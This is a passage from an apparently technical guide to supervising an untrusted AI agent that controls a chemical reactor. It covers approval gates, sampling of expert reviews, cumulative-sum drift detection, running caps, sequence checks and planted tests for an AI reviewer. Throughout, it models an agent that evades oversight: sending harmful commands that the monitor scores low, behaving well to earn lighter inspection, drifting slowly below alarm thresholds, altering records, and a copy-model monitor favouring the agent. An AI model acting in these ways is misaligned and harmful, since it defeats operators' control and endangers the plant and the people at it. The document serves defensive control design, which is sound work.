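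Some of the frameworks did worse than the models. One lost 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, and another lost one of two approvals that arrived together. In a banking test, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, and the software made the transfer anyway. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal faults, so their figures don't show how often such failures happen in normal use. Still, on a reactor a lost approval can be as dangerous as an ignored rejection, because an expert who approves a dump may turn to something else while the valve stays shut.

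### Tests to run first

Engineers can base tests on these failures. They should fill the doser with water and watch the equipment itself, because the software's log may be wrong.

1. Request a dose and a pump stop in one step, and leave the dose unanswered. Neither should happen.
2. Reject a dose, then restart the software. The doser should stay shut.
3. Approve a dose and restart the software before the doser opens. It should open exactly once.
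4. Approve one of two simultaneous requests and reject the other. Only the approved command should run.
5. Cancel an approved dose, and let another expire. Nothing should arrive later.
6. Approve a dose, then change the amount or simulate a rise in temperature. The gate should refuse it.
7. Try to operate the doser by every other route the agent can reach. Each attempt should fail.
8. Simulate a loss of cooling while a request is waiting. The fallback should start the standby pump on time.

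The first and last tests conflict. A pause has to hold all of the agent's commands, so the fallback needs its own route to the pump.

If a language model relays the reviewer's decision, passing a test once is weak evidence that it will do so reliably. Deng and colleagues saw no rejected action go ahead in 100 trials of each model, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7 percent. At that rate, if reviewers rejected 100 doses a year, about four could go ahead anyway. Fixed code is much easier to test because it gives the same result every time.

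The reviewers also need testing. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review like any other control, with timing and failures that need to be evaluated directly. At the reactor, engineers could disconnect the doser, mix a few unsafe requests into the normal ones, and count how many of the unsafe ones the reviewers approve.

### Whether approval mainly shifts the blame

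Critics object that an approval step often gives the operator responsibility without control. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such operators "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The objection seems right for the person with ten reactors and a request every 30 seconds, because nobody can fairly blame them for missing one bad command among 2,880 in a day.

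The usual response is to ask for approval less often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that approving every action turns into rubber-stamping at high volumes, and recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. A reviewer who checks three doses a day, with independent readings and half an hour for each, has a real chance of stopping a bad one.

This answers most of the objection, but approval can still be weak protection even when reviewers have few decisions to make. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had only 12, and with the best display they still approved 24 percent of the bad actions. That would reduce the risk about fourfold, but Frederickson's draft counts a layer only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold. Trained operators may do better, but a plant should give approval no credit in its risk calculation until it has measured how well its own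 reviewers perform. If managers rely on approval anyway, they share the responsibility for the bad actions that get through.

Good records make it easier to assign that responsibility fairly. A record of an approval doesn't show what the reviewer knew, but the evidence stored in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design would let investigators see whether the screen showed any reason to refuse the dose. Reviewers must also be free to say no. If a supervisor questions every rejection because of the lost production, reviewers will soon approve every dose.

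## Divide limited expert review between single disasters and accumulated harm

The reactor's three daily catalyst doses take up three of the experts' 12 reviews, which leaves nine for the other 285 commands. Few of those commands could cause an accident alone, but together they can ruin equipment.

One badly timed dose could wreck the reactor. This is a concentrated failure, in which one command or a few do all the harm. An AI agent could also change the cooling pump's speed abruptly several times a day when a gradual change would do. No single change causes measurable damage, but suppose that after 1,000 of them the pump's bearing wears out years early and costs $20,000 to replace. This is a diffuse failure, in which harm adds up over many commands that each do too little damage to matter.

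An expert needs to review a dose before the doser opens, but can review the pump later. An expert who notices an abrupt speed change a week later can't undo the wear on the bearing, but can prevent the next change and save most of the bearing's life. By then, the expert can also see how the pump vibrated after the speed change.

Nuclear inspectors plan for both patterns. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion from protracted diversion. In abrupt diversion, a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material in one action, while in protracted diversion it removes small amounts that add up to the same quantity. Inspectors can detect abrupt diversion with checks during an accounting period, and protracted diversion by comparing the material's recorded and measured totals over the whole period. The glossary also describes a system that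 compares a nuclear operator's declarations with independent sensor data before an often irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel.

### What 12 reviews can catch

Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful commands they examine, which is plausible for a difficult task. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) reports that people typically make errors 20 to 30 percent of the time in complex inspections, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had error rates in that range with the best display.

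If the experts choose their 12 commands at random, the chance that they catch one particular harmful dose is

(12 / 288) × 0.80 = 3.3 percent

If they review all three doses beforehand, the chance is 80 percent.

Now suppose that 2 percent of the other 285 commands, or 5.7 a day, are slightly harmful. Nine random reviews a day would catch an average of

9 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.144 a day

The first catch would come after about 7 days and 40 harmful commands. If the experts used all 12 reviews on randomly chosen commands, it would come after about 5 days and 30 harmful commands.

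Reserving three reviews for the doses therefore allows about ten more abrupt speed changes, which use up $200 of the bearing's life. If a bad dose would cause $2 million of damage, reserving the reviews is worthwhile as long as the agent has more than about a 1 in 7,700 chance of trying one. If the experts can review the day's doses as a single plan in the time of one review, they have 11 reviews left for other commands and first catch a harmful command after about 32 of them.

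The general formula for random review is

average number of harmful commands up to the first catch = N / (n × d)

where N is the number of commands a day, n the number of reviews a day and d the share of harmful commands that reviewers catch. How often the agent sends harmful commands makes no difference to this number. If only 0.2 percent were harmful instead of 2 percent, the first catch would take about 70 days, but the agent would still have sent only about 40. Being patient gains it time but not extra damage.

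These are averages. About one time in 20, the first catch would take three weeks or more, by which time the agent would have sent nearly 120 harmful commands.

The table compares ways to review a series of harmful commands. It assumes that operators stop the agent the first time reviewers catch one, and that the agent sends at most one bad dose a day.

| Which commands the experts review | When | Average number of harmful commands carried out |
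|---|---|---|
| All three doses | Before the doser opens | 0.25 |
| All three doses | The same evening | 1.25 |
| 12 of all 288, at random | Afterwards | 30 |
| Nine of the 285 ordinary ones, at random | Afterwards | 40 |

It may be tolerable for an average of 30 or 40 bad pump speeds to get through before review catches one. For doses, even an average of 0.25 is high, because it means the first bad dose gets through one time in five. The reactor still needs its interlock and automatic checks.

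If experts reviewed 12 random commands a day from the robot policy that sends 864,000, they would make their first catch only after an average of 90,000 harmful movements. If they instead reviewed 12 recordings of whole tasks a day, and the robot did 400 tasks a day, they would make their first catch after an average of about 42 harmful tasks.

### When reviewers miss slight harm

Reviewers will probably catch fewer than 80 percent of slightly harmful commands. An expert who sees four times the usual amount of unreacted feed has a clear reason to refuse a dose, but a pump speed that changes a little too fast looks much like normal operation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The table shows how lower catch rates affect the results of nine random reviews a day.

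| Share of slight harm that reviewers catch | Harmful commands up to the first catch | Days | Share of the bearing's life used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 7 | 4% |
| 40% | 79 | 14 | 8% |
| 20% | 158 | 28 | 16% |
| 5% | 633 | 111 | 63% |

At 5 percent, the bearing has about a one in five chance of wearing out before anyone catches a single harmful command. The plant would get little protection from its nine reviews a day.

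Doubling the catch rate helps as much as doubling the number of reviews, and it may be easier. Reviewers could examine an hour of pump speeds and vibration at a time instead of single commands. Suppose an hour takes three times as long to review as a command, so the experts can cover only three hours a day, and they catch 10 percent of the harmful commands in those hours. The first catch would come after about 80 harmful commands, compared with 158 if they reviewed single commands and caught 20 percent of the harmful ones they reviewed.

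Operators should measure the catch rate for slight harm separately from the rate for bad doses. Zhu and Cai likewise call for experiments on whether people detect planted errors and how well they supervise several tasks at once.

### How many reviews to pay for

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a formula for balancing the cost of review against the harm from unreviewed actions. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

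T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here β represents the way errors spread from one unreviewed action to another. The cost is lowest at

a = (c − h) / 2βh

when that value lies between 0 and 1. In the book's example, β is 1.5, h is about a third of c, and the best choice is to leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed. This answer is sensitive to rounding. It requires h to be 0.3 of c, whereas an exact third gives 67 percent and so increases the number of reviews by half. The book presents the formula as a conceptual model, not an estimate from data.

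For a plant, it makes more sense to apply the formula to each kind of command than to the average. The expected harm from an unreviewed dose could easily exceed the cost of a review, and under the formula every dose would then be reviewed. But the formula undervalues reviews of ordinary commands because it includes only the harm from the command under review. Catching one abrupt speed change is useful mainly because it stops the hundreds that would follow.

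For diffuse harm, engineers can start with the total they are prepared to tolerate. If they want the first catch to come after 100 harmful commands on average, the number of random reviews they need is

n = 285 / (100 × d)

At a catch rate of 40 percent, this comes to about seven reviews a day. At 20 percent, it is about 14, more than the experts can do.

### Ranking by suspicion and sampling at random

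Having experts review the commands that a monitor scores as most suspicious works well if harmful commands get high scores. If a third of the top-ranked commands are harmful, for example, the experts will probably catch one on the first day. But an agent that has learned what the monitor detects can send harmful commands that get low scores, and the experts will never see them.

| How the experts use nine reviews | First catch if the monitor recognises the harm | First catch if it doesn't |
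|---|---|---|
| Nine at random | 7 days | 7 days |
| Six by suspicion, three at random | Less than a day | 21 days |
| Nine by suspicion | Less than a day | Never |

Assigning three of the nine reviews at random hardly slows detection of the harm that the monitor recognises, and it gives the experts some chance of finding the harm that the monitor misses. A plant with a poor monitor should assign more of its reviews at random.

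Random reviews also show how much the monitor might be missing. If the experts review three ordinary commands a day for 100 days and find no harm, they can be 95 percent confident that they would recognise harm in fewer than 1 percent of such commands. If they catch only 80 percent of harmful commands, the agent could still be sending three or four slightly harmful ones a day. A few months without a finding are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. Reviews of commands chosen for looking suspicious can't support even this estimate, because those commands don't represent the rest.

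The ranking should account for the damage a command could do. Suppose the monitor estimates a 30 percent chance that a setpoint change will cause $100 of harm, while a feed cut has a 1 percent chance of needlessly spoiling a $20,000 batch. The expected losses are $30 and $200, so the experts should review the feed cut first. *CASEL* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of software agents, selecting actions for review by their possible consequences and reversibility roughly halved severe side effects compared with selecting them by uncertainty.

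This kind of ranking may help most when reviews are scarce. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared ways to divide a limited number of trials among test scenarios for AI agents. They weighted each failure by its impact and measured what each method found as a share of what an ideal tester could have found. With only 50 trials, about 6 percent of their collection, a risk-aware method found 86 percent, while dividing the trials evenly found 25 percent. The advantage shrank as the number of trials grew. The reactor's experts are in a similar position because they see about 4 percent of commands, but the test scenarios, unlike the commands, couldn't change to avoid the tester.

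### Rules for tightening inspection

Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which inspectors examine a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accept or refuse the whole lot based on the number of defects. They choose the sample size using an acceptance quality limit, which ISO, the international standards body, describes as the highest average percentage of defective items considered acceptable. ISO (1999) lists operations, maintenance work and records among what inspectors can sample this way, so a plant could treat a day's ordinary commands as a lot.

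Inspectors tighten or relax their checks according to rules set in advance. In the food-inspection examples in FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, inspectors start with normal inspection and switch to tightened inspection if they refuse two of five consecutive lots. They return to normal inspection after accepting five lots in a row. After ten lots without a refusal, they may switch to reduced inspection, which ends if they refuse a single lot. Under SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspectors also stop accepting goods through sampling after refusing five lots under tightened inspection.

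A plant should also set such rules in advance, but these are too lenient for an untrusted agent. Suppose the experts refuse any day on which their nine random reviews find a harmful command. If 2 percent of commands are harmful and the experts catch 80 percent of the harmful ones they review, they would refuse about 13.5 percent of days. It would take 24 days on average to get two refusals within five days, and by then the agent would have sent almost 140 harmful commands. The plant should tighten inspection after one confirmed finding.

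Rewarding good behaviour with fewer reviews is also risky, because an agent could behave well for ten days to earn reduced inspection and then start causing harm. If the experts cut their random reviews from nine to three, the agent could send about 120 harmful commands before they caught one, instead of 40. Operators should therefore keep a minimum number of random reviews and never relax the review of doses. They should also disregard the earlier record when the agent changes, for example to a new version of the AI model. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) similarly covers a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and inspectors apply it separately to each new producer or process.

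The IAEA's methods are a better guide here because its inspectors have to consider deliberate concealment. They carry out some routine inspections without notice or on random dates. At nuclear fuel factories, the operator sends its data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors may then arrive at short notice. A plant can do the same by having the agent record each command and the reasons for it in a log the agent can't alter, and only then drawing the random sample, which the agent must not be able to predict.

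The glossary also states that a sample of only large items can't represent a population of large and small ones, so inspectors should sample the two groups separately. Clean reviews of the reactor's catalyst doses therefore provide no evidence about how the agent runs the pump.

### What a finding must trigger

By the time the experts catch their first abrupt speed change, the agent has probably sent about 39 others. Software can search all of the past week's roughly 2,000 commands for the same pattern without using any expert reviews, then search older records to find when it began. Engineers should also inspect the bearing. According to the IAEA, an anomaly in a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that material is missing, and inspectors find out by checking the material itself.

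The response should depend on what the experts found:

| Finding | Immediate response | What to search |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly harmful ordinary command | Tighten the limit on that kind of command | Past commands with the same pattern, and the equipment they affected |
| A harmful dose, caught before the doser opens | Withdraw the agent's access to the doser | Every earlier dose, including approved ones |
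| An attempt to alter records or avoid review | Withdraw the agent completely | Everything since the last record that people verified independently |

Operators may be tempted to let the agent continue after a harmful dose because the review worked. But if reviewers miss 20 percent of harmful doses, the chance that at least one of the next five gets through is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

Withdrawing the agent at once over a slightly harmful command might be excessive. Even careful reviewers sometimes object to harmless commands. If they did so 5 percent of the time, nine reviews a day would produce a false finding about every two days. Operators can tighten a speed limit immediately, since a mistaken limit does little harm, and ask a second expert to confirm the finding before taking stronger action. If the agent then finds another way to cause the same harm, operators should withdraw it.

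Before closing a case, engineers should look beyond the agent's explanation for independent evidence of an innocent cause, such as a faulty speed sensor. Similarly, the IAEA can carry out a special inspection if a state's explanations and the results of routine inspections don't give it enough information.

Tightened inspection normally means more reviews, but the experts only have time for 12, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) warns that routine requests use up the attention that dangerous ones need. Operators can instead make the agent send fewer commands. If it sends one every ten minutes instead of every five, and the pattern of harm stays the same, experts doing nine random reviews will catch the first harmful command after the agent has sent about 20 of them, instead of 40.

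### Harm that fits neither class

Some damage builds up slowly until it causes a sudden failure. Repeated heating and cooling can make a crack grow in the reactor's wall without affecting production, until one more cycle bursts the vessel. The early cycles look like diffuse harm even though they lead to a concentrated failure. The average time to the first catch is a poor guide here because an unusually late catch could come after the rupture.

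Suppose the vessel would burst after 2,000 severe cycles. An agent that caused 48 a day, as in the earlier example of repeated fallbacks, would burst it in about six weeks. Engineers could allow 500 cycles, which the agent would use up in ten days, and then require a wall inspection and a person's approval for any more. The limit needs a wide margin because inspections also miss cracks. See and colleagues cite studies in which inspectors who used a penetrating dye to reveal surface flaws found only about half of them.

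Some harm is also too rare for random review to catch reliably but not serious enough to justify approval in advance. If the agent deliberately spoils one batch a month with a feed cut, nine random reviews a day would take more than three years to catch one. But a spoiled batch is easy to notice, so operators should have an expert trace each one back through the commands that preceded it, even if the monitor found nothing suspicious.

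Random review of commands, like the gate, can't detect a command that the agent never sent, and a late command may look correct in the log. The experts should therefore use some of their random reviews to examine the state of the plant at randomly chosen times, whether or not the agent sent a command then, and ask what it should have done.

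## Watch for harm built from commands that are harmless one by one

Even a perfect review of each command would miss harm that comes from the way commands combine. An electric motor, for example, draws several times its normal current while it starts, which heats its windings, so manufacturers limit how often it may start. Suppose the limit for the reactor's standby pump is six starts an hour. An AI agent that stops the pump to save power, and restarts it whenever the vessel warms slightly, might start it 12 times in an hour. Each start is a sensible response to the temperature, and a reviewer who saw only the seventh, the first over the limit, would have no reason to refuse it.

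Order can matter as much as timing, even when the materials and amounts are the same. Chemistry students learn to add acid to water and never water to acid, because a little water poured into concentrated acid can boil and spit. Totals matter too, since an empty 1,000-litre tank can hold any one of eleven 100-litre additions but not all eleven.

### How a vent fault led to an empty drum

A simulated fault in *OperAItor* shows how permitted commands can together stop a plant. Ten minutes into the run, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor began to fail, and within another ten minutes it could open only a fifth of the way. Without an agent, the plant stopped at 178 minutes because too much liquid had collected at the bottom of the distillation column.

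GPT-5 nano could respond every five minutes. With only a format and range check on its commands, it repeatedly cut the feed and changed the reactor's pressure setpoint. The plant ran past 178 minutes, and at about 188 minutes the simulation repaired the vent. But the changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The reflux drum, which collects condensed liquid from the top of the column, ran low, and a safety function stopped the plant at about 237 minutes, nearly 50 minutes after the repair. When a language model judged each command first, the plant stopped in the same way at about 246 minutes.

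The amount of liquid in the drum depends on two flows:

rate of change = vapour condensed − liquid withdrawn

Cutting the feed to relieve the reactor can reduce the vapour that reaches the condenser. This can slowly empty a drum elsewhere in the plant, an effect that is not apparent from any single feed cut.

The length of the test also mattered. Under the study's timing rules, this run was due to end at about 248 minutes, so the judged agent came within two minutes of counting as a success. With the digital twin choosing among commands, the plant ran until the test ended, but this was a single run and the test ended only an hour after the repair. Testers should keep watching for several hours after a fault has ended.

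### Why a forecast can come too late

The twin's success suggests that forecasting one command at a time can sometimes prevent this kind of harm, but Rosenthal's distillation study found a case where it mostly fails. When the agent's targets followed the drifting purity, the gate passed each early proposal because the harm depended on targets the agent had not yet proposed.

Each 30-minute forecast spanned six decisions but included only the agent's first. At the operating point with the worst drift, the gate eventually refused 23 of 120 proposals. All 23 were forecast to break a limit within the first five minutes, so the other 25 minutes of the forecast gave no useful warning.

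A longer forecast would probably not have helped. If the ordinary controller can hold the column steady at a slightly wrong target, the forecast looks as stable after two hours as after 30 minutes. A reflux drum that is already draining, however, will keep draining even if the agent sends no more commands. Longer forecasts can therefore reveal the delayed effects of earlier commands, but not harm that depends on later ones.

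### Base rules on the plant's condition

One defence is to write rules about the state of the plant rather than about individual commands. The state reflects everything that has happened so far, so a rule such as "no addition may take the tank above 900 litres" stops the tenth 100-litre addition without anyone counting the first nine.

In *OperAItor*, the safety function stops the plant when the drum holds less than about 10.6 kilomoles of liquid, and the agent may not request a level below 16. Engineers could add a rule that switches control of the feed and pressure to a fallback whenever the drum falls below 16 kilomoles, whichever commands caused the fall. At the plant's normal flow, about 153 kilomoles enter the drum each hour. If that inflow fell by a tenth and withdrawals stayed the same, the fallback would have about 21 minutes to act before the safety function stopped the plant.

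However, a controller can hide a problem by compensating for it. The drum's controller keeps the level steady by withdrawing less product, but once it has shut off that flow, it can't compensate any further. The example reactor might stay at 60 °C while its cooling valve gradually opens from 40 to 95 percent. The rules should therefore cover the controllers' outputs, such as valve positions, as well as the temperatures and levels they hold.

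*OperAItor*'s statistical monitor does this by combining 34 measurements with the outputs of all eight controllers. It looks for unusual values and for broken relationships between them, so engineers don't have to name every dangerous state in advance. In four separate tests, it confirmed three sudden faults within two minutes but took 8.5 minutes to confirm the gradual vent failure. During a long fault, the monitor would already be raising an alarm, so a second problem could go unnoticed.

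Giving the agent more information does not reliably replace such rules. In further tests on six scenarios that had gone badly, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini received extra descriptions of the plant and its control loops. In several trials, both models kept proposing more reflux, which draws liquid from the drum, while the drum was draining.

### Keep running totals with hard caps

Some harm doesn't show up in any single sensor reading. A thermometer can't show how often a pump has started, so software has to count the starts and refuse any beyond the limit. The dry-room plant's guard already does this for setpoints by limiting their total change.

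The software should count the pump's starts over the previous 60 minutes rather than reset the count on the hour. With an hourly reset, the agent could start the pump six times just before ten o'clock and six times just after.

A total also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose the distillation agent moves a target by 0.1 percentage points at each decision. A limit on the change from the last accepted target would never stop it, but a 0.5-point cap on the total change from the original specification would refuse the sixth move, 25 minutes after the first.

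Changes in opposite directions need two totals: the net change, which shows how close the reactor vessel is to its limit, and the sum of all movements, which is a better guide to wear. If the agent raises the reactor's setpoint by 1 °C and lowers it again 50 times, the net change is zero, but the cooling valve has moved 100 times.

A cap can cause harm if it blocks a command that the plant needs. If the agent has used all six of the pump's hourly starts when the main cooling fails, the fallback must either overheat the motor or leave the vessel without cooling. Engineers could let the agent use four starts an hour and reserve two for the fallback.

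### Detect a slow drift with a cumulative sum

Caps take effect only when a drift reaches the limit, and operators would like to know sooner. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) is a standard way for factories to detect small, lasting changes. It adds up small departures from normal and signals a change when the total is too large to be a likely result of chance.

Suppose that every five minutes, software compares the feed entering the reactor with the amount that the measured heat accounts for. In normal running, the difference x averages zero, but measurement errors give it a standard deviation of 0.2 litres. The software divides each difference by 0.2 to get y, and updates a sum C:

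new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + y − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running sum C exceeds the threshold h. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up, and a second sum tracks changes in the other direction. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a difference that averages 0.2 litres above normal adds about 0.5 to C per reading, so the alarm comes after around ten readings.

The statistics textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm for most of the shifts in this table. The figure for the smallest shift comes from a standard approximation.

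| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Extra unreacted feed per reading | Average readings before an alarm | Time | Total extra feed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 465 (a false alarm) | 39 hours | None |
| 0.25 | 0.05 litres | About 140 | 12 hours | 7 litres |
| 0.5 | 0.1 litres | 38 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 3.8 litres |
| 1 | 0.2 litres | 10.4 | 52 minutes | 2.1 litres |
| 2 | 0.4 litres | 4.0 | 20 minutes | 1.6 litres |

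A simpler test raises an alarm only when a single reading is three standard deviations from normal. It would take 44 readings, or 3 hours 40 minutes, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so plants often run both tests.

The slowest drift in the table does the most harm before an alarm. An agent can therefore do more damage by going slowly when the test is a cumulative sum, whereas under random review going slowly gained it time but no extra damage before the first catch. Engineers can make the test more sensitive to small shifts by reducing k. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift they want to detect, and that a small k makes the test slower to detect large shifts.

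The false-alarm rate also limits how many quantities a plant can track. If engineers ran separate tests on 20 quantities with independent errors, they would get a false alarm about every two hours, or 12 a day, which is enough to occupy the experts completely. Raising h from 5 to 8 would bring the combined rate back to about one every 40 hours, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 16 readings instead of 10.

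All these figures are based on the assumption that the error in one reading is unrelated to the error in the next. In a slow process, errors often persist, which makes false alarms more common. Engineers should therefore try the test on the plant's own records before relying on it.

Operators can make the test temporarily more sensitive when they return control to an agent after a problem. Starting the sum at 2.5 instead of 0 reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35. False alarms become slightly more frequent, at one per 430 readings.

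An alarm also gives investigators a rough place to start, because they can examine the commands sent since the sum was last zero. In the textbook's example, the process changed at the eighth reading and the alarm came at the twelfth, but the sum had been above zero since the second. The search may therefore include some commands that did not contribute to the harm.

### Limit the damage before detection

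The averages in the table describe a steady drift, such as a leaking feed valve would cause. An agent that adjusted its behaviour to the readings might do more harm, so engineers also need to know the worst case. If the sum starts at zero and no alarm has occurred after n readings, the total measured difference can't exceed

0.2 × (h + nk) litres

For a day of 288 readings, this is 0.2 × (5 + 144), or about 30 litres. That would raise the unreacted feed from its usual 10 litres to 40 litres, the amount that made the catalyst dose in the earlier example dangerous.

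Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, study this problem for attackers who falsify sensor or control signals. Such attackers can stay close to the plant's expected behaviour and change the signals only a little at each step. Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier detection methods and found that many did not limit the damage from such an attack. They propose setting detectors to the same average time between false alarms, then comparing the most damage an undetected attacker could do under each. By this measure, the reactor's test allows about 30 litres a day with one false alarm every 39 hours.

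A hard cap gives a much tighter limit. If the software stops the feed when the estimated unreacted amount reaches 20 litres, the measured build-up can't exceed 10 litres, however slowly it happens. The cumulative sum is still useful because it usually gives a warning before the feed has to stop.

The cap depends on an accurate estimate of the unreacted feed. Random errors of 0.2 litres per reading would add up to a typical error of about 3.4 litres after a day. A meter that always read 0.05 litres too low would leave more than 14 litres a day out of the running total, so the cap would not account for them. Technicians should therefore measure the unreacted feed directly at regular intervals, for example by analysing a sample, and correct the total.

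### Forecast the whole plan

If an agent has to submit its next several commands together, the digital twin can simulate them in order. For the reactor, a plan might include the day's feed changes, pump stops and catalyst doses. Simulating the whole plan could reveal that a dose would arrive soon after a planned pump stop, even if each command would pass on its own.

The gate then has to hold the agent to the plan, as it would with a plan that an expert had approved in advance. If the agent omits, reschedules or adds a command, the twin has to run again.

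Many agents respond to events as they happen and can't plan a whole day. The monitor can instead forecast what would happen if the agent kept repeating its latest action. If the agent raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C, repeating that change at each of the next 48 decisions would add 24 °C in four hours. The forecast shows that the plant needs a cap, even though the monitor doesn't have to refuse the first change.

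Engineers can rarely simulate everything the agent might do. With five possible commands at each of six decisions, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences. At a minute each, one computer would need almost 11 days to simulate them all. Running totals rule out many sequences, and engineers can search the rest for the worst outcomes before they connect the agent.

A plan forecast should also cover what happens when a fault ends. *OperAItor*'s twin treated any fault as lasting for the whole forecast. That is reasonable while nobody knows when the repair will come, but a command that compensates for a broken vent may be wrong once the vent works again. Engineers should simulate the plan both with the fault continuing and with it repaired, and the agent's emergency changes should expire after a repair unless the monitor approves them again.

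### Check the order and timing

Commands in a well-run process usually follow a recognisable order. *Sequence-aware Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Caselli, Zambon and Kargl, 2015) presents a detector based on this idea. According to a student report on machine-learning intrusion detection, the detector learns the system's states and how likely each is to follow another, then compares this model with the system's behaviour. The report says it produced few false alarms. In a companion chapter, Caselli, Zambon and colleagues (2015) examined real traffic in three industrial protocols and described how valid messages in the wrong place in a sequence could disrupt a plant.

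A year of the reactor's records would contain about 1,100 catalyst doses. If the cooling had been running for at least ten minutes before each one, a dose immediately after a pump stop would stand out. The engineers would have to collect these records before they connected the agent, or the model might learn to treat the agent's bad habits as normal.

Rare events are a weakness of this approach. Operators might dump a batch once in ten years, so a model trained on one year of records would probably flag a necessary dump as abnormal. The fallback's emergency commands should therefore follow written rules, without waiting for the sequence model's output.

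The number of states can also grow too quickly. Ten devices that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. The student report describes a related project that solved this problem with a two-layer model. Engineers can also build a separate model for each part of the plant, but these may miss problems like the one with the reflux drum, where a change in one part causes harm in another.

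Later work has moved from network messages towards the physical process. *Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems* describes a method that automatically infers rules about which sensor and actuator states may occur, and in what order, and checks them while the plant runs. For the reactor, one rule might be "after any pump stop, add no catalyst until the cooling has run for ten minutes". Engineers can read and correct a rule like this more easily than a table of probabilities.

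Kabasele Ndonda proposes a detector that also checks timing, since two catalyst doses might follow the correct order but come two minutes apart instead of eight hours. These methods were developed mainly in response to outside attackers, but most of them should carry over to an AI agent because they check the pattern of commands rather than the sender's permission.

### Keep one record for all agents and shifts

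None of these defences works if each part of the plant keeps its own count. Suppose one agent controls the reactor's temperature and another schedules maintenance. In one hour, the first starts the standby pump four times to cool the vessel, and the second starts it three times to test it. Each agent has stayed within the limit of six starts, but the motor has started seven times. This can happen even if the agents don't cooperate or know about each other.

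The software should therefore keep a total for each piece of equipment, not for each agent. The total must include commands from people, the fallback and any other route to the controller. If only one start remains and two agents request it at once, the gate must reserve it for one before it responds to the other request.

Shift changes cause a similar problem. An operator who approves a small setpoint increase in the morning may not know that two colleagues approved similar increases during the night. Each approval request should show the total change since the original setpoint and who approved each step.

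The running totals must also carry over from one shift to the next. An eight-hour shift contains 96 readings, but the slowest drift in the table takes about 140 on average to raise an alarm. Resetting the cumulative sum at each shift change would often erase the evidence before the drift became detectable. So would resetting it whenever the software restarts or the agent is updated. People should reset a total only for a physical reason, such as a new bearing or a laboratory measurement of the unreacted feed.

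*OperAItor*'s tamper-evident log is a useful model for the shared record. To track wear and build-up, the record should rely on what the equipment did rather than on the commands it received. For example, a motor's current shows every start, including those made with the button beside the pump.

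## Test an untrusted AI reviewer with planted scenarios

Caps, running totals and sequence rules catch the patterns that engineers have thought of, but some plans are too complicated for these checks. Suppose the reactor's AI agent submits a 40-step, six-hour plan for restarting after maintenance, and cites a laboratory result, a supplier's data sheet and two operators' notes in its reasons. Rules can check each step and a digital twin can predict the temperatures, but neither can check whether the data sheet supports the agent's claims. An expert could, but might need most of a day.

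If a weaker AI model that the operators trust can't follow the plan either, they could use a more capable model as an untrusted monitor. When a rule or a trusted model can check the plan, they should use that instead, because they have less reason to doubt its answer.

An untrusted monitor that is a copy of the agent may share its errors or favour its proposals. The twin's physical forecast avoids this problem because it doesn't use the agent's reasons. If a catalyst dose is forecast to bring the vessel to 84 °C, the twin would predict the same temperature whether those reasons were sound, confused or dishonest.

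Operators should therefore let an untrusted reviewer refuse commands that pass the other checks, but never let it overrule their refusals. If it approves a harmful command, the other checks still protect the plant as well as they did before the reviewer was added, provided nobody has relaxed them since. The reviewer should also be unable to delay a command that can't wait.

### Build the scenarios from the hazard study

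A planted scenario is a harmful command that testers give a monitor to see whether the monitor catches it. The facility's hazard study is the best source of these commands, because testers who rely on their imagination will tend to choose dangers they already worry about.

Blakely (2026), of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, used this approach in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* to test software that looks for signs of an attack in plant data. The test used nine disturbances, derived from a systems-theoretic analysis of a real facility, each at four levels of severity. One disturbance puts readings where they never normally go, while others are subtle enough that an operator looking at them could miss them.

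Disturbances of medium severity are the most informative. Blakely's mildest disturbances are hard to separate from normal variation, and an ordinary limit alarm can catch some of the most severe. At the second level, readings often stray far from normal without crossing a limit and triggering the alarm.

The same is true of catalyst doses. In the earlier approval example, a dose produced a peak of 66 °C with the usual 10 litres of unreacted feed in the vessel and 84 °C with 40 litres. If the peak rises evenly with the amount of feed, testers could plant these doses:

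| Unreacted feed | Forecast peak | What the scenario tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | 66 °C | Whether the reviewer refuses a normal dose |
| 25 litres | 75 °C | Whether it notices a moderate build-up |
| 40 litres | 84 °C | Whether it refuses a dangerous dose that the 86 °C forecast limit allows |
| 50 litres | 90 °C | The forecast limit, which should refuse the dose without the reviewer |

The last three assume that the cap on unreacted feed has failed, since the reviewer is there for harm that the other checks miss.

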